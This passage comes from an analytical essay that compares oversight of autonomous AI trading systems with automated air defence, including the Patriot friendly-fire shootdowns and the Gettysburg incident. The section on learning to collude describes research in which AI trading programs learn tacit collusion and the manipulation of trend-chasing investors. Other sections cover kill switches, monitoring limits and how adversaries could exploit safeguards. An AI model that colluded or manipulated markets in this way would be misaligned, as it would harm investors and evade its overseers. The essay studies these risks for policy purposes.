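Tyler's arrangement does not show how common learned strategies are. In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that for now trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

Breeden's source was *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body. The review draws on discussions with the board's members and gives no counts. The most common use they described was as a small component of a larger trading system, such as a price forecast for a conventional execution algorithm. Some systems also let AI choose an exchange or split up a parent order. Members did not report using generative AI, the kind that produces text, to trade directly. The review supports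 Breeden's general point, but because it concentrates on trading, it offers little evidence about research.

FMSB also states that no trading system runs with full autonomy, meaning that people supervise the system and can intervene. This is true of Tyler as well. A firm can meet that test with a strategy that no person devised or could explain. The AFM likewise reports that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, but its 2023 study had already found widespread use of machine learning in algorithmic trading.

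The Bank of England and the FCA published better numbers in October 2026, from a survey of 196 financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
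|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except where certain actions need approval | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

At most 9 percent of the firms used agents for sensitive jobs such as executing trades, or expected to within a year. So the firms did not foresee the quick change that Breeden thought possible. Breeden's evidence was that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling every seven months, and later about every four. Task length measures what the systems can do, but firms may be slower to trust them with money.

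The survey covers banks and insurers as well as trading firms, so it can't show how much trading the most adventurous firms do. It also asks about agents, a narrower category than trading programs, so a bank could truthfully answer that none of its agents execute trades even if its ordinary algorithms send millions of orders.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report from November, as summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This is good evidence that large firms still distrust the newest systems, but the same caution applies here, because it does not mean that a person at these firms picks every trade.

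There are small exceptions. The economist Alejandro Lopez Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, mentions strategies that managed 50 million and were based on language models, the systems behind chatbots. If that figure is in dollars, the whole portfolio was smaller than the sale Citigroup's trader meant to make in May 2022.

Lopez Lira also points out that these models have no clear trading rules or objective function, the formula that defines success. This would leave even more of the strategy to the machine. The developers of a conventional learning system write down a numerical goal, much as a trader in the Almgren–Chriss model chooses λ, but someone who asks a language model to "grow the fund without taking undue risk" also leaves it to decide what "undue" means.

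Some managers are already considering which jobs such agents could replace. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a Risk.net article, one manager imagines swapping ten traders for eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Two people would then supervise work that ten used to do, and only one would specialise in risk.

### Learning to collude

Several learning programs can together produce a result that none of their owners chose, even if every firm keeps its program within the firm's limits. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this by simulating a market with AI traders. 凤凰网 reports that the programs could come to manipulate prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's actions.

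A simplified example, which is not their model, shows why this can happen. Two programs are each given the true value of a share, which is $12 above its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all their shares. The same opportunity then comes up repeatedly.

| | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
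| Both compete | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

In a single round, each program does best by buying aggressively. If its rival holds back, the aggressive program can earn $20,250 instead of $18,000. But if the rival detects the unusually large price rise and competes from then on, the aggressive program gains $2,250 once and loses $2,000 in every later round.

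If each round matters d times as much as the one before it, holding back pays when

2,000 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 2,250

which is true when d is above about 0.53. A program that gives future profits even moderate weight therefore has a reason to hold back. Nobody has to tell it so, because it can try buying more, find that its later profits fall, and stop. The AFM describes the same process among programs that learn that undercutting a competitor's price only provokes the competitor to cut its own. Economists call the result tacit collusion, because it involves no agreement.

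In the example, competing programs close $8 of the $12 gap between the share's price and its value, while colluding programs close only $6. Investors who sell to the colluding programs therefore get a lower price, and the price contains less information about what the company is worth.

Pre-trade limits would not prevent this kind of collusion, because colluding programs send smaller orders than competing ones. Loss limits would not trigger either, because neither firm loses money. To detect the collusion, a regulator would have to compare the two firms' trading with what competition would have produced, which it seldom knows.

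FMSB is less worried about collusion. It imagines two firms whose learning programs set prices for the same corporate bonds, and argues that the risk is in principle no different from that with two human traders or two conventional algorithms. This is partly right, because people can also learn to avoid a price war. But human traders who collude often discuss it in messages that investigators can find, while two programs that have learned to avoid a price war may leave only a record of ordinary orders.

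FMSB's example also includes a danger that can arise without a rival. A program may treat a price movement it caused as a market signal and trade faster in response, pushing the price further. The hand-written algorithm behind the large E-mini sale in 2010 had a related flaw, because it set its pace by trading volume, which its own sales helped increase. An engineer could find that flaw by reading the instruction that set its pace, but a learned strategy may contain no such instruction.

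Dou and Goldstein have since studied programs that plan, which choose an action partly for its effect on later moves. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports their finding that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

One way to exploit investors who chase rising prices is to buy early, wait for the rise to attract them, and then sell them the shares at the higher price. When the price turns, the same investors sell and deepen the fall. This resembles the behavioural hacking that Scharre warns of. If a program could work out this scheme for itself, a firm could end up using it without meaning to.

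Both studies show what learning or planning programs can do in artificial markets. Neither establishes that any real firm's programs have colluded. A real market also has many more traders, who enter and leave and may disrupt a tacit arrangement by competing.

### A market of language models

Programs can also herd, or make the same trades at the same time, without gaining anything from it. If many firms build their agents on the same few language models, the agents may interpret news the same way and all sell at once. The AFM describes how a false post in April 2025 about a pause in US tariffs helped swing the S&P 500 from a 4.7 percent fall to a 3.4 percent gain before the White House denied it. Human traders can read a false post too, so the episode is better evidence of the danger of a shared source than of AI's role.

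Central banks have started to test for herding directly. On June 4, 2026, the Bank for International Settlements launched a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are partners in the project (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The simulation will compare the models with rule-based managers under the same controlled conditions. Researchers will look at how the models interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time.

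The comparison with fixed rules is the most useful part of the design. If both kinds of manager sell together after bad news, the news may be responsible. If only the language models do, the cause is more likely to be something they share. According to BIS's project summary, *Project Logos*, the team also wants to examine whether stress amplifies the effect and which interventions change the agents' behaviour. The team has not yet published results.

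An earlier experiment suggests that the answers won't simply repeat what economists know about people. *LLM Trading*, by Henning, Ojha and colleagues, used a well-known laboratory market in which people tend to produce bubbles and crashes even though they know the asset's true value. The experiment replaced the people with language models, sometimes copies of one model and sometimes several different models trading against each other.

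The study's longer version, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), concludes that markets of language models are not similar to human ones and should not stand in for them. Regulators therefore can't assume that safeguards designed around human panic will suit these agents. The differences could make markets calmer or less stable, depending on the agents and the conditions, so there is good reason to run simulations before firms deploy the agents widely.

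### A halt for faulty AI

Besides discussing what individual firms should do, Breeden asks in the speech whether regulators can observe and contain the combined behaviour of many agents. Breeden also asks whether markets need a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presents this safeguard as something to explore and does not give a design.

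Circuit breakers would already stop US share trading if AI agents caused a steep enough fall. A separate halt for faulty AI would help only if it acted sooner or stopped only the agents at fault. Acting sooner requires a reliable warning sign, and Menkveld and colleagues' work on sudden price moves suggests that one is hard to find.

Stopping only the faulty agents requires knowing which model produced each order. European firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but ten firms could build ten different algorithms on the same language model. An exchange that saw only the algorithms' names would not know that they shared a model. If regulators switched off a widely used model, they would remove the agents that were buying as well as those that were selling, much as buyers and sellers both disappeared in 2010 when careful firms all stopped trading.

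Breeden also suggests looking at whether the agents' goals could include public policy aims, which might mean penalising a program for trades that add to volatility. Such a penalty could act earlier than a halt. But a firm that gave up profit this way would be at a disadvantage against firms that didn't, so regulators would probably have to require the penalty of every firm and then check that retraining had not weakened it.

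In November, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. A year earlier, Hall had told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

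These statements are compatible, since the 2025 one described conditions at the time and the 2026 one described what could happen. In November 2026 the committee still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions to be limited, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. The committee wanted safeguards to grow with the authority firms give to agents, and warned that harm could arise even when every system did what its owner intended.

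### Control without understanding

People have arguably kept control but changed its form. They still choose the goal, provide the capital and set the limits. FMSB stresses that the limits sit outside the AI, in separate software. A firm that connects a $10 million position limit to its orders can't build a larger position, whether a person or an AI devised the strategy. Knight's case shows that understanding a strategy doesn't replace a working limit.

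The opposing view is that people no longer understand what they are limiting. Somebody has to choose the $10 million limit, and choosing sensibly requires knowing how the strategy could go wrong. Limits on size and loss also miss collusion and spoofing, in which every order can look normal. Two Sigma's staff could at least compare the model an employee had allegedly altered with the approved one. But when a system keeps learning, it may be hard to tell an unwanted change from the improvement the firm hoped for.

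In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) considered how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability and proposed a strict standard for managers. As quoted in Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, the standard requires managers to have an understanding of their algorithm "deeper than just a simplified first-order interpretation of its behaviour", along with internal stop limits and a kill switch. Hall also holds managers who choose a complex system over a simpler one responsible for any trouble the added complexity causes.

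FMSB expects practical limits on how well complex models can be explained, and recommends putting more effort into monitoring what the models do. Hall and FMSB agree that a named person should answer for the algorithm, but they differ on how much that person has to understand. Making a manager responsible gives them a strong reason to be careful, but if nobody can explain the model, the manager can't either.

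Monitoring results works well for things that happen often. If a model forecasts a price every second, staff can soon tell whether its forecasts are any good. It works badly for rare events. Suppose a program has the same small chance, p, of doing something harmful on any trading day. The chance that it does nothing harmful for 1,000 days is

(1 − p)^1000

and this is still 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. A clean record of 1,000 trading days, or roughly four years, is therefore compatible with a fault that appears about once every 16 months. Retraining the program makes the record less useful, because part of it then describes a program that no longer exists.

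The claim that human control has only changed form is strongest for the amount a firm can lose, because a working limit doesn't depend on anyone understanding the strategy. The claim is much weaker for the strategy itself. At a firm whose system learns its own rules, people have chosen an aim and a budget, and calling the result a human strategy stretches the term. For a military planner, better evidence that people keep the strategy comes from firms where someone decides on each trade or writes the rules.

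Even the weaker form of control requires work that many firms have not done. FMSB wants to rely on ongoing monitoring, but in the October survey only about half of the firms that answered in full reported such monitoring of their AI systems. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems, according to 凤凰网, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Some of this ignorance has little to do with how opaque machine learning is, and firms could reduce it by demanding more information before they buy.

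## Has a similar split held in air defence?

Air defence crews supervised machines they only partly understood long before trading firms began buying AI from outside suppliers. In January 1984 the US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. In one of its modes, Patriot can detect a target, classify it and fire without human approval. Its use in two wars against Iraq is the closest armed forces have to a record of people setting limits while a machine runs engagements.

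### Modes and limits

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Computers in the control station classify the objects that the radar tracks. According to MIT Technology Review, they display the results as icons on a screen, and the system exchanges coded signals with friendly planes, a process called identification friend or foe (IFF).

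*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two firing modes. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

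People also decide where to put the battery, what it should defend, which mode it uses and whether its launchers are on standby or ready to fire. Once the battery is in automatic mode, the crew has few ways to influence how it selects and carries out engagements. Hawley describes the mode as mostly all or nothing, whereas a trader can adjust several limits on an execution algorithm.

The Army adapted that mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and a machine can more easily mistake one object for another. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too quickly for a person to take part in each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army trust the mode too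 much.

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons. The crew can set rules in advance for which contacts to treat as threats, based on features such as speed and course. Depending on the settings, Aegis then either waits for a person's consent to fire or fires without it. These rules and settings resemble a trader's control parameters more closely than Patriot's single switch does.

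### Two aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged that it did this well. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

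In late March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, which the rules allowed them to do in self-defence. Their missile destroyed the Tornado and killed both airmen.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. Hawley recounts that they told batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could still choose a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

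On April 2, electromagnetic interference caused the Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the batteries to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it began searching with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

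The precaution that followed the first accident helped cause the second. Standby had become the only thing preventing a launch at a false target, so "ready" now amounted to an order to fire, but the director still used the word in its old sense. The fund company in the 2010 flash crash made a similar mistake when it told its algorithm to sell at 9 percent of volume. In both cases a person gave an instruction that sounded reasonable without seeing what the machine would do with it in the current conditions.

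A rule against shooting at aircraft would not have been enough to prevent either accident. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol pointed out that Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at a plane. But Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile, and in the second case it was aiming at a missile that did not exist. A limit on targets protects friendly aircraft only if the system classifies them as aircraft, just as Citigroup's soft warning about the basket's total value needed a working price feed.

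### Two out of how many?

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights) in the same 30 days. The Defense Science Board adds that about 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, so there were millions of occasions when a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. Multiplying sorties by batteries gives roughly 2.5 million.

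| Two friendly aircraft out of | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | How often Patriot's target was friendly when it fired |
| 41,000 sorties | About 1 in 20,000 | The risk to an aircraft on one flight |
| About 2.5 million pairings of a flight and a battery | Less than 1 in a million | How rarely a possible encounter ended in a mistaken shot |

The same two accidents make Patriot look reckless by the first rate and almost perfect by the last, because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. The 18 percent partly reflects how few missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 percent of its engagements would have hit friendly aircraft.

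That doesn't excuse the accidents, because commanders chose the mode for this war, not for one with 900 missiles. The Defense Science Board found that a largely automatic way of operating would suit heavy missile attacks but poorly suited the conditions in Iraq. By choosing the mode, commanders in effect decided how much danger to friendly aircraft to accept in return for faster protection against missiles. That decision belongs to operational command, so part of the failure lay in the work that people had kept for themselves.

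None of these rates includes false alarms that did not lead to a launch. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war. Riggs saw the system report incoming missiles that did not exist and mistake American aircraft for missiles, while its operators wondered what was real. Classification errors were evidently more common than the two shootdowns suggest, and some crews must have held their fire. Nobody has published a full count of these errors, or of the typing errors that trading firms' hard blocks catch.

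### Training people to trust the system

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If anything, engagements were rarer than once a day. About 60 batteries were on duty for 30 days and had nine real missiles to engage, so at that rate an average battery would have waited 200 days to engage one.

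*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the operators' training did not cover this. The Army's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement. The Army also often gave key positions in the control stations to inexperienced people.

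Hawley concludes that the Army had set its crews up for automation bias, and is reluctant to blame the crews, who did what they were trained to do. This explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, whereas the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown on April 2 had not meant to approve a shot. Better training could have helped in both cases, but the director mainly needed to know which decisions the machine was about to make.

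In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about its plans for automatic mode. According to Hawley, an investigator said after the war that he had predicted in it everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This is Hawley's account of his own prediction, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and the Board called for more human oversight and control. Knight Capital also had a warning, from an earlier accident, and repaired only the system that had failed.

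Scharre, who compares the approving officer to a circuit breaker, takes a more favourable view of human control. A fully autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, whereas people stopped Patriot after each error in 2003, and each error brought down one aircraft. Knight's router repeated its mistake for 45 minutes. But stopping a weapon does not necessarily correct the fault. Commanders made a change after Patriot shot down the Tornado, and it still shot down the F/A-18.

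The second correction was much stricter. The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took Patriot out of action, according to Hawley. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the lost protection did the coalition no harm.

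Hawley would keep automatic firing, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. But crews need long experience with difficult cases to learn when to trust the machine. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications and to practise situations like those of 2003, but it had not made the training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

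### The Gettysburg shootdown

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that people on the cruiser had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that was attacking the ships.

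Much of the equipment that should have corrected the mistake was unreliable. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed repeatedly. Gettysburg's IFF equipment had too, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. The cruiser had also had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the launches. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the cruiser had labelled the two jets "unknown".

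The investigators nevertheless treated the launch as a human decision. They found that the commanding officer was wrong to shoot, given all the information available, and had a poor grasp of the situation that the ship's control room team could not correct. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

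Some of the mistakes came before the commanding officer had to decide anything. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts the lack of joint training first among the causes. Its summary of the shootdown does not mention software, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

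People and automation were therefore both at fault, but an officer made the final decision to fire. Faulty systems had removed evidence that the jets were friendly, and people had failed to notice that it was missing. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much each contributed, because the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions. New equipment did not prevent the mistake. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes Gettysburg as the first ship of its class to complete a modernisation that included its air defences.

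The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire after someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute, so the order could only have prevented a third shot. That was a real danger because the ship had also targeted another F/A-18.

A crew can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct information from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own wrong judgement instead. Telling crews to trust the machine less could therefore have done harm in this case, even though it could have helped over the Red Sea.

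### An experiment on automation bias

Accidents cannot show how often people follow bad advice from a machine, because cases in which they ignored it rarely become public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to use features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy.

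After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning. People who had done well in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers.

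A changed answer does not necessarily show bias, because the advice was correct about half the time. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no crew, no commander and no lives at stake. They also made their own choice before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot crew starts with the machine's classification and may never form an independent opinion.

The frequent errors in the advice also make the test less realistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A Patriot operator who has seen thousands of correct classifications may therefore be more prone to this bias than someone given advice that is wrong half the time.

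Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets also distinguished more sharply between well-tested advisers and those still in training. These results give some support to Hawley's view that training matters, but the cadets may have changed fewer answers simply because they were better at recognising the planes. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public.

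### From one battery to a larger force

Air defence has kept the same formal division as many trading firms, with people setting limits and machines acting within them, and it has failed in similar ways. In both fields, people can keep the decisions they should and still make them badly. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado, but people had chosen the system's mode, shortened the training and left the system's known errors out of that training. Gettysburg's officers kept the decision to fire, but that did little good when they lacked an accurate picture of what was in the sky.

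These cases are much weaker evidence about a force in which machines run most engagements. Patriot and Aegis defended particular places or ships, mostly against objects coming towards them. An attacking force would also have to search for targets, decide which were worth the ammunition and adjust as the enemy moved. In 2003 the coalition could tighten control over every battery after two accidents because the Iraqi air force was grounded and few missiles were arriving. A commander facing hundreds of missiles might have to leave a faulty system switched on.

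The record also cannot settle the argument about flash wars, because the shootdowns involved one side's weapons and aircraft, and the pilots had no software to fire back automatically. A closer test was a less well-known accident in the same invasion, when an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Nobody was killed, and the incident went no further. If the aircraft and the battery had both been set to return fire automatically, one mistaken identification could have led to a second attack before the commanders of either knew about the first.

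## Where does the comparison with war break down?

Rival trading firms have no common commander, but they use the same exchanges and answer to the same regulators, so markets can contain an accident in ways that enemy armies cannot. When an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery in 2003, there were commanders who could order both the pilot and the battery's crew to stop because they belonged to the same coalition, but enemies have no such shared commander.

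### An authority over both sides

Regulators can require every exchange to halt trading, but no institution could impose such a rule on two armies fighting each other. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) describes a meeting four days after the crash between the SEC's chair at the time, the heads of six markets and the brokerage industry's own regulator. They agreed on a framework for stronger circuit breakers. On June 10 the SEC (2010) approved trading halts for individual shares in the S&P 500, which every exchange had to apply.

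Having an authority did not guarantee a halt, though. The Dow's fall of 9.16 percent was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. Schapiro adds that just before the steepest part of the fall, two exchanges stopped routing orders to a third because they believed its systems were faulty, which the third disputed. Governments also have partial substitutes for an arbiter, such as hotlines and ceasefires, but both sides have to agree to use them.

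People can also profit by slowing a fall in price. Someone who buys a $40 share for $20 expects to make money, and the purchase absorbs some of the selling. Outsiders have no comparable incentive to slow an escalating battle.

### Trades can be cancelled

As the markets closed on May 6, 2010, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last trade at or before 2:40. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* puts the total at 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Some shares had sold for a penny because the only remaining bid was a stub quote, which a market maker leaves at an absurd price without expecting anyone to accept it. The cancellations let sellers keep their shares and buyers their money.

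The remedy was only partial. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but someone who had sold one for $16.50 did not, because the exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60 percent off. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about 2 billion shares changed hands in those 20 minutes, more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Up to 40 million shares traded further away, and the exchanges let the trades between 10 and 60 percent away stand.

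Cancelling trades can also do harm. A firm might buy a cheap share and sell a futures contract to offset the risk. If the exchange then cancels the purchase, the firm loses the share but still has the contract. Four commenters on new cancellation rules warned of this kind of exposure and wanted exchanges to correct the price instead.

The SEC found that the exchanges had chosen the 60 percent threshold through a process that was unclear to traders and added to the confusion. In September it approved fixed thresholds for events that affect many securities at once: 30 percent for 20 or more securities, and 10 percent for five to 19.

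Most of what sellers lost in the crash had gone to buyers, who could give it back. No authority could reverse the deaths of the crew of the Tornado that Patriot shot down. Destroyed equipment can't be given back either, because when a missile destroys a radar, nobody gains a radar that they could return.

However, many military acts remain reversible until the last moment. Scharre recounts how an American aircrew launched a guided weapon at the coordinates of a suspected Serbian radar in 1999. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's sensor became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field.

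Armed forces can therefore let machines detect and track, and leave the irreversible step to a person. This would not remove all the danger. In the fictional war between the United States and China, each side mistook the other's reversible precautions for signs of an attack.

### The cost of stopping first

Tyler Capital gave up some trading when it used its kill switch, and nothing worse happened. A country that switches off its automated defences may lose more. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* gives the example of two countries whose cyber defences automatically strike back at an attacker. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information, B's defences attack A's computers, and A's defences respond. The fight can then spread to new networks without anyone deciding to spread it. If officials in B notice and switch off their defences, A's may keep attacking.

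Defense One calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. An accidental war may be slightly more hopeful, because if neither side wants it, each would prefer to stop as long as it could rely on the other to stop too. These invented figures show one side's losses in such a case.

| | The other side stops | The other side continues |
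|---|---|---|
| This side stops | 1 | 30 |
| This side continues | 5 | 10 |

Suppose this side thinks the other will stop with probability q. Its expected loss is q + 30(1 − q) if it stops and 5q + 10(1 − q) if it continues. Stopping is better only if q is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Both sides can want peace and still keep fighting because neither is that confident the other will stop.

Rivals find it hard to trust each other in a crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but Scharre points out that an American denial would have been useless, because the United States would also have denied a real attack. An exchange avoids this problem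 by halting trading for everyone at once, so no trader has to guess what the others will do.

Stopping an automated system can be safe in war. The order that in effect took Patriot out of action in 2003 did the coalition no harm, and a commander can sometimes switch off one system while others cover for it. But stopping is most dangerous during a heavy attack, which is also when armed forces have the strongest reason to use automation.

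### Losses that do not add up

A trading firm can value its shares, bonds and futures in dollars, add up its possible losses, and set a limit on the total. Its owners generally can't lose more than they invested, and even Knight's failure ended with a competitor buying the firm. A commander has no common unit for adding a sunk ship to an ally's loss of confidence, and a country's losses in a war have no similar limit.

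Commanders can cap some things, such as the number of missiles, the area and the hours of an operation, without assigning them a value. But separate caps have the same weakness as Citigroup's separate limits on each share. Every strike can stay within its own limit while the total damage exceeds what a commander would have approved. A planning system can combine everything into a single score, as the one in the CSBA war games did, but whoever writes the scoring formula then decides how to weigh an ally's confidence against ships.

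### An opponent who wants the machine to fail

A rival trading firm wants the market to keep working so that it can profit. Even Navinder Sarao, who manipulated E-mini prices, needed other people to keep trading and the exchange to pay out. An enemy in war doesn't need its opponent's systems to work and may try to make them fail. Scharre lists hacking, false data and exploiting predictable behaviour among the ways to do this.

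A low failure rate is therefore less reassuring in war. Suppose a program misreads one situation in 100,000. A trading firm will seldom encounter the fault if situations arise at random, but an enemy who discovers which situation causes it can try to create that situation every time. Safeguards become targets too, because an enemy who could operate the other side's kill switch could disarm it.

Such behaviour also occurs in markets, and the law can be slow to catch it. US authorities took five years to accuse Sarao. In armed forces, the people who receive orders also provide some protection. Scharre notes that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as a crude trick, whereas an autonomous weapon cannot consider the wider context. This is a reason to keep people in the system even where a machine is more accurate in ordinary conditions.

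### How much practice the machines get

The four algorithms in Beason and Wahal's study sent about 290 million child orders, while Patriot had nine ballistic missiles to engage in the 2003 war. Even if all nine attempts succeeded, an army could learn little from the result about the system's reliability, because a system that failed 28 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of nine successes in a row.

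Exercises can make up for some of the missing experience if armies act on the results. According to Scharre, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The Army therefore had evidence of the problem without needing a war.

Daily use does not expose every fault either. Knight's router ran for years with Power Peg on its servers, and the fault did no damage until somebody reused an old setting. Traders get far more practice than commanders in ordinary conditions, but both have little experience of the rare conditions in which their systems are most likely to fail.

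### Physical limits

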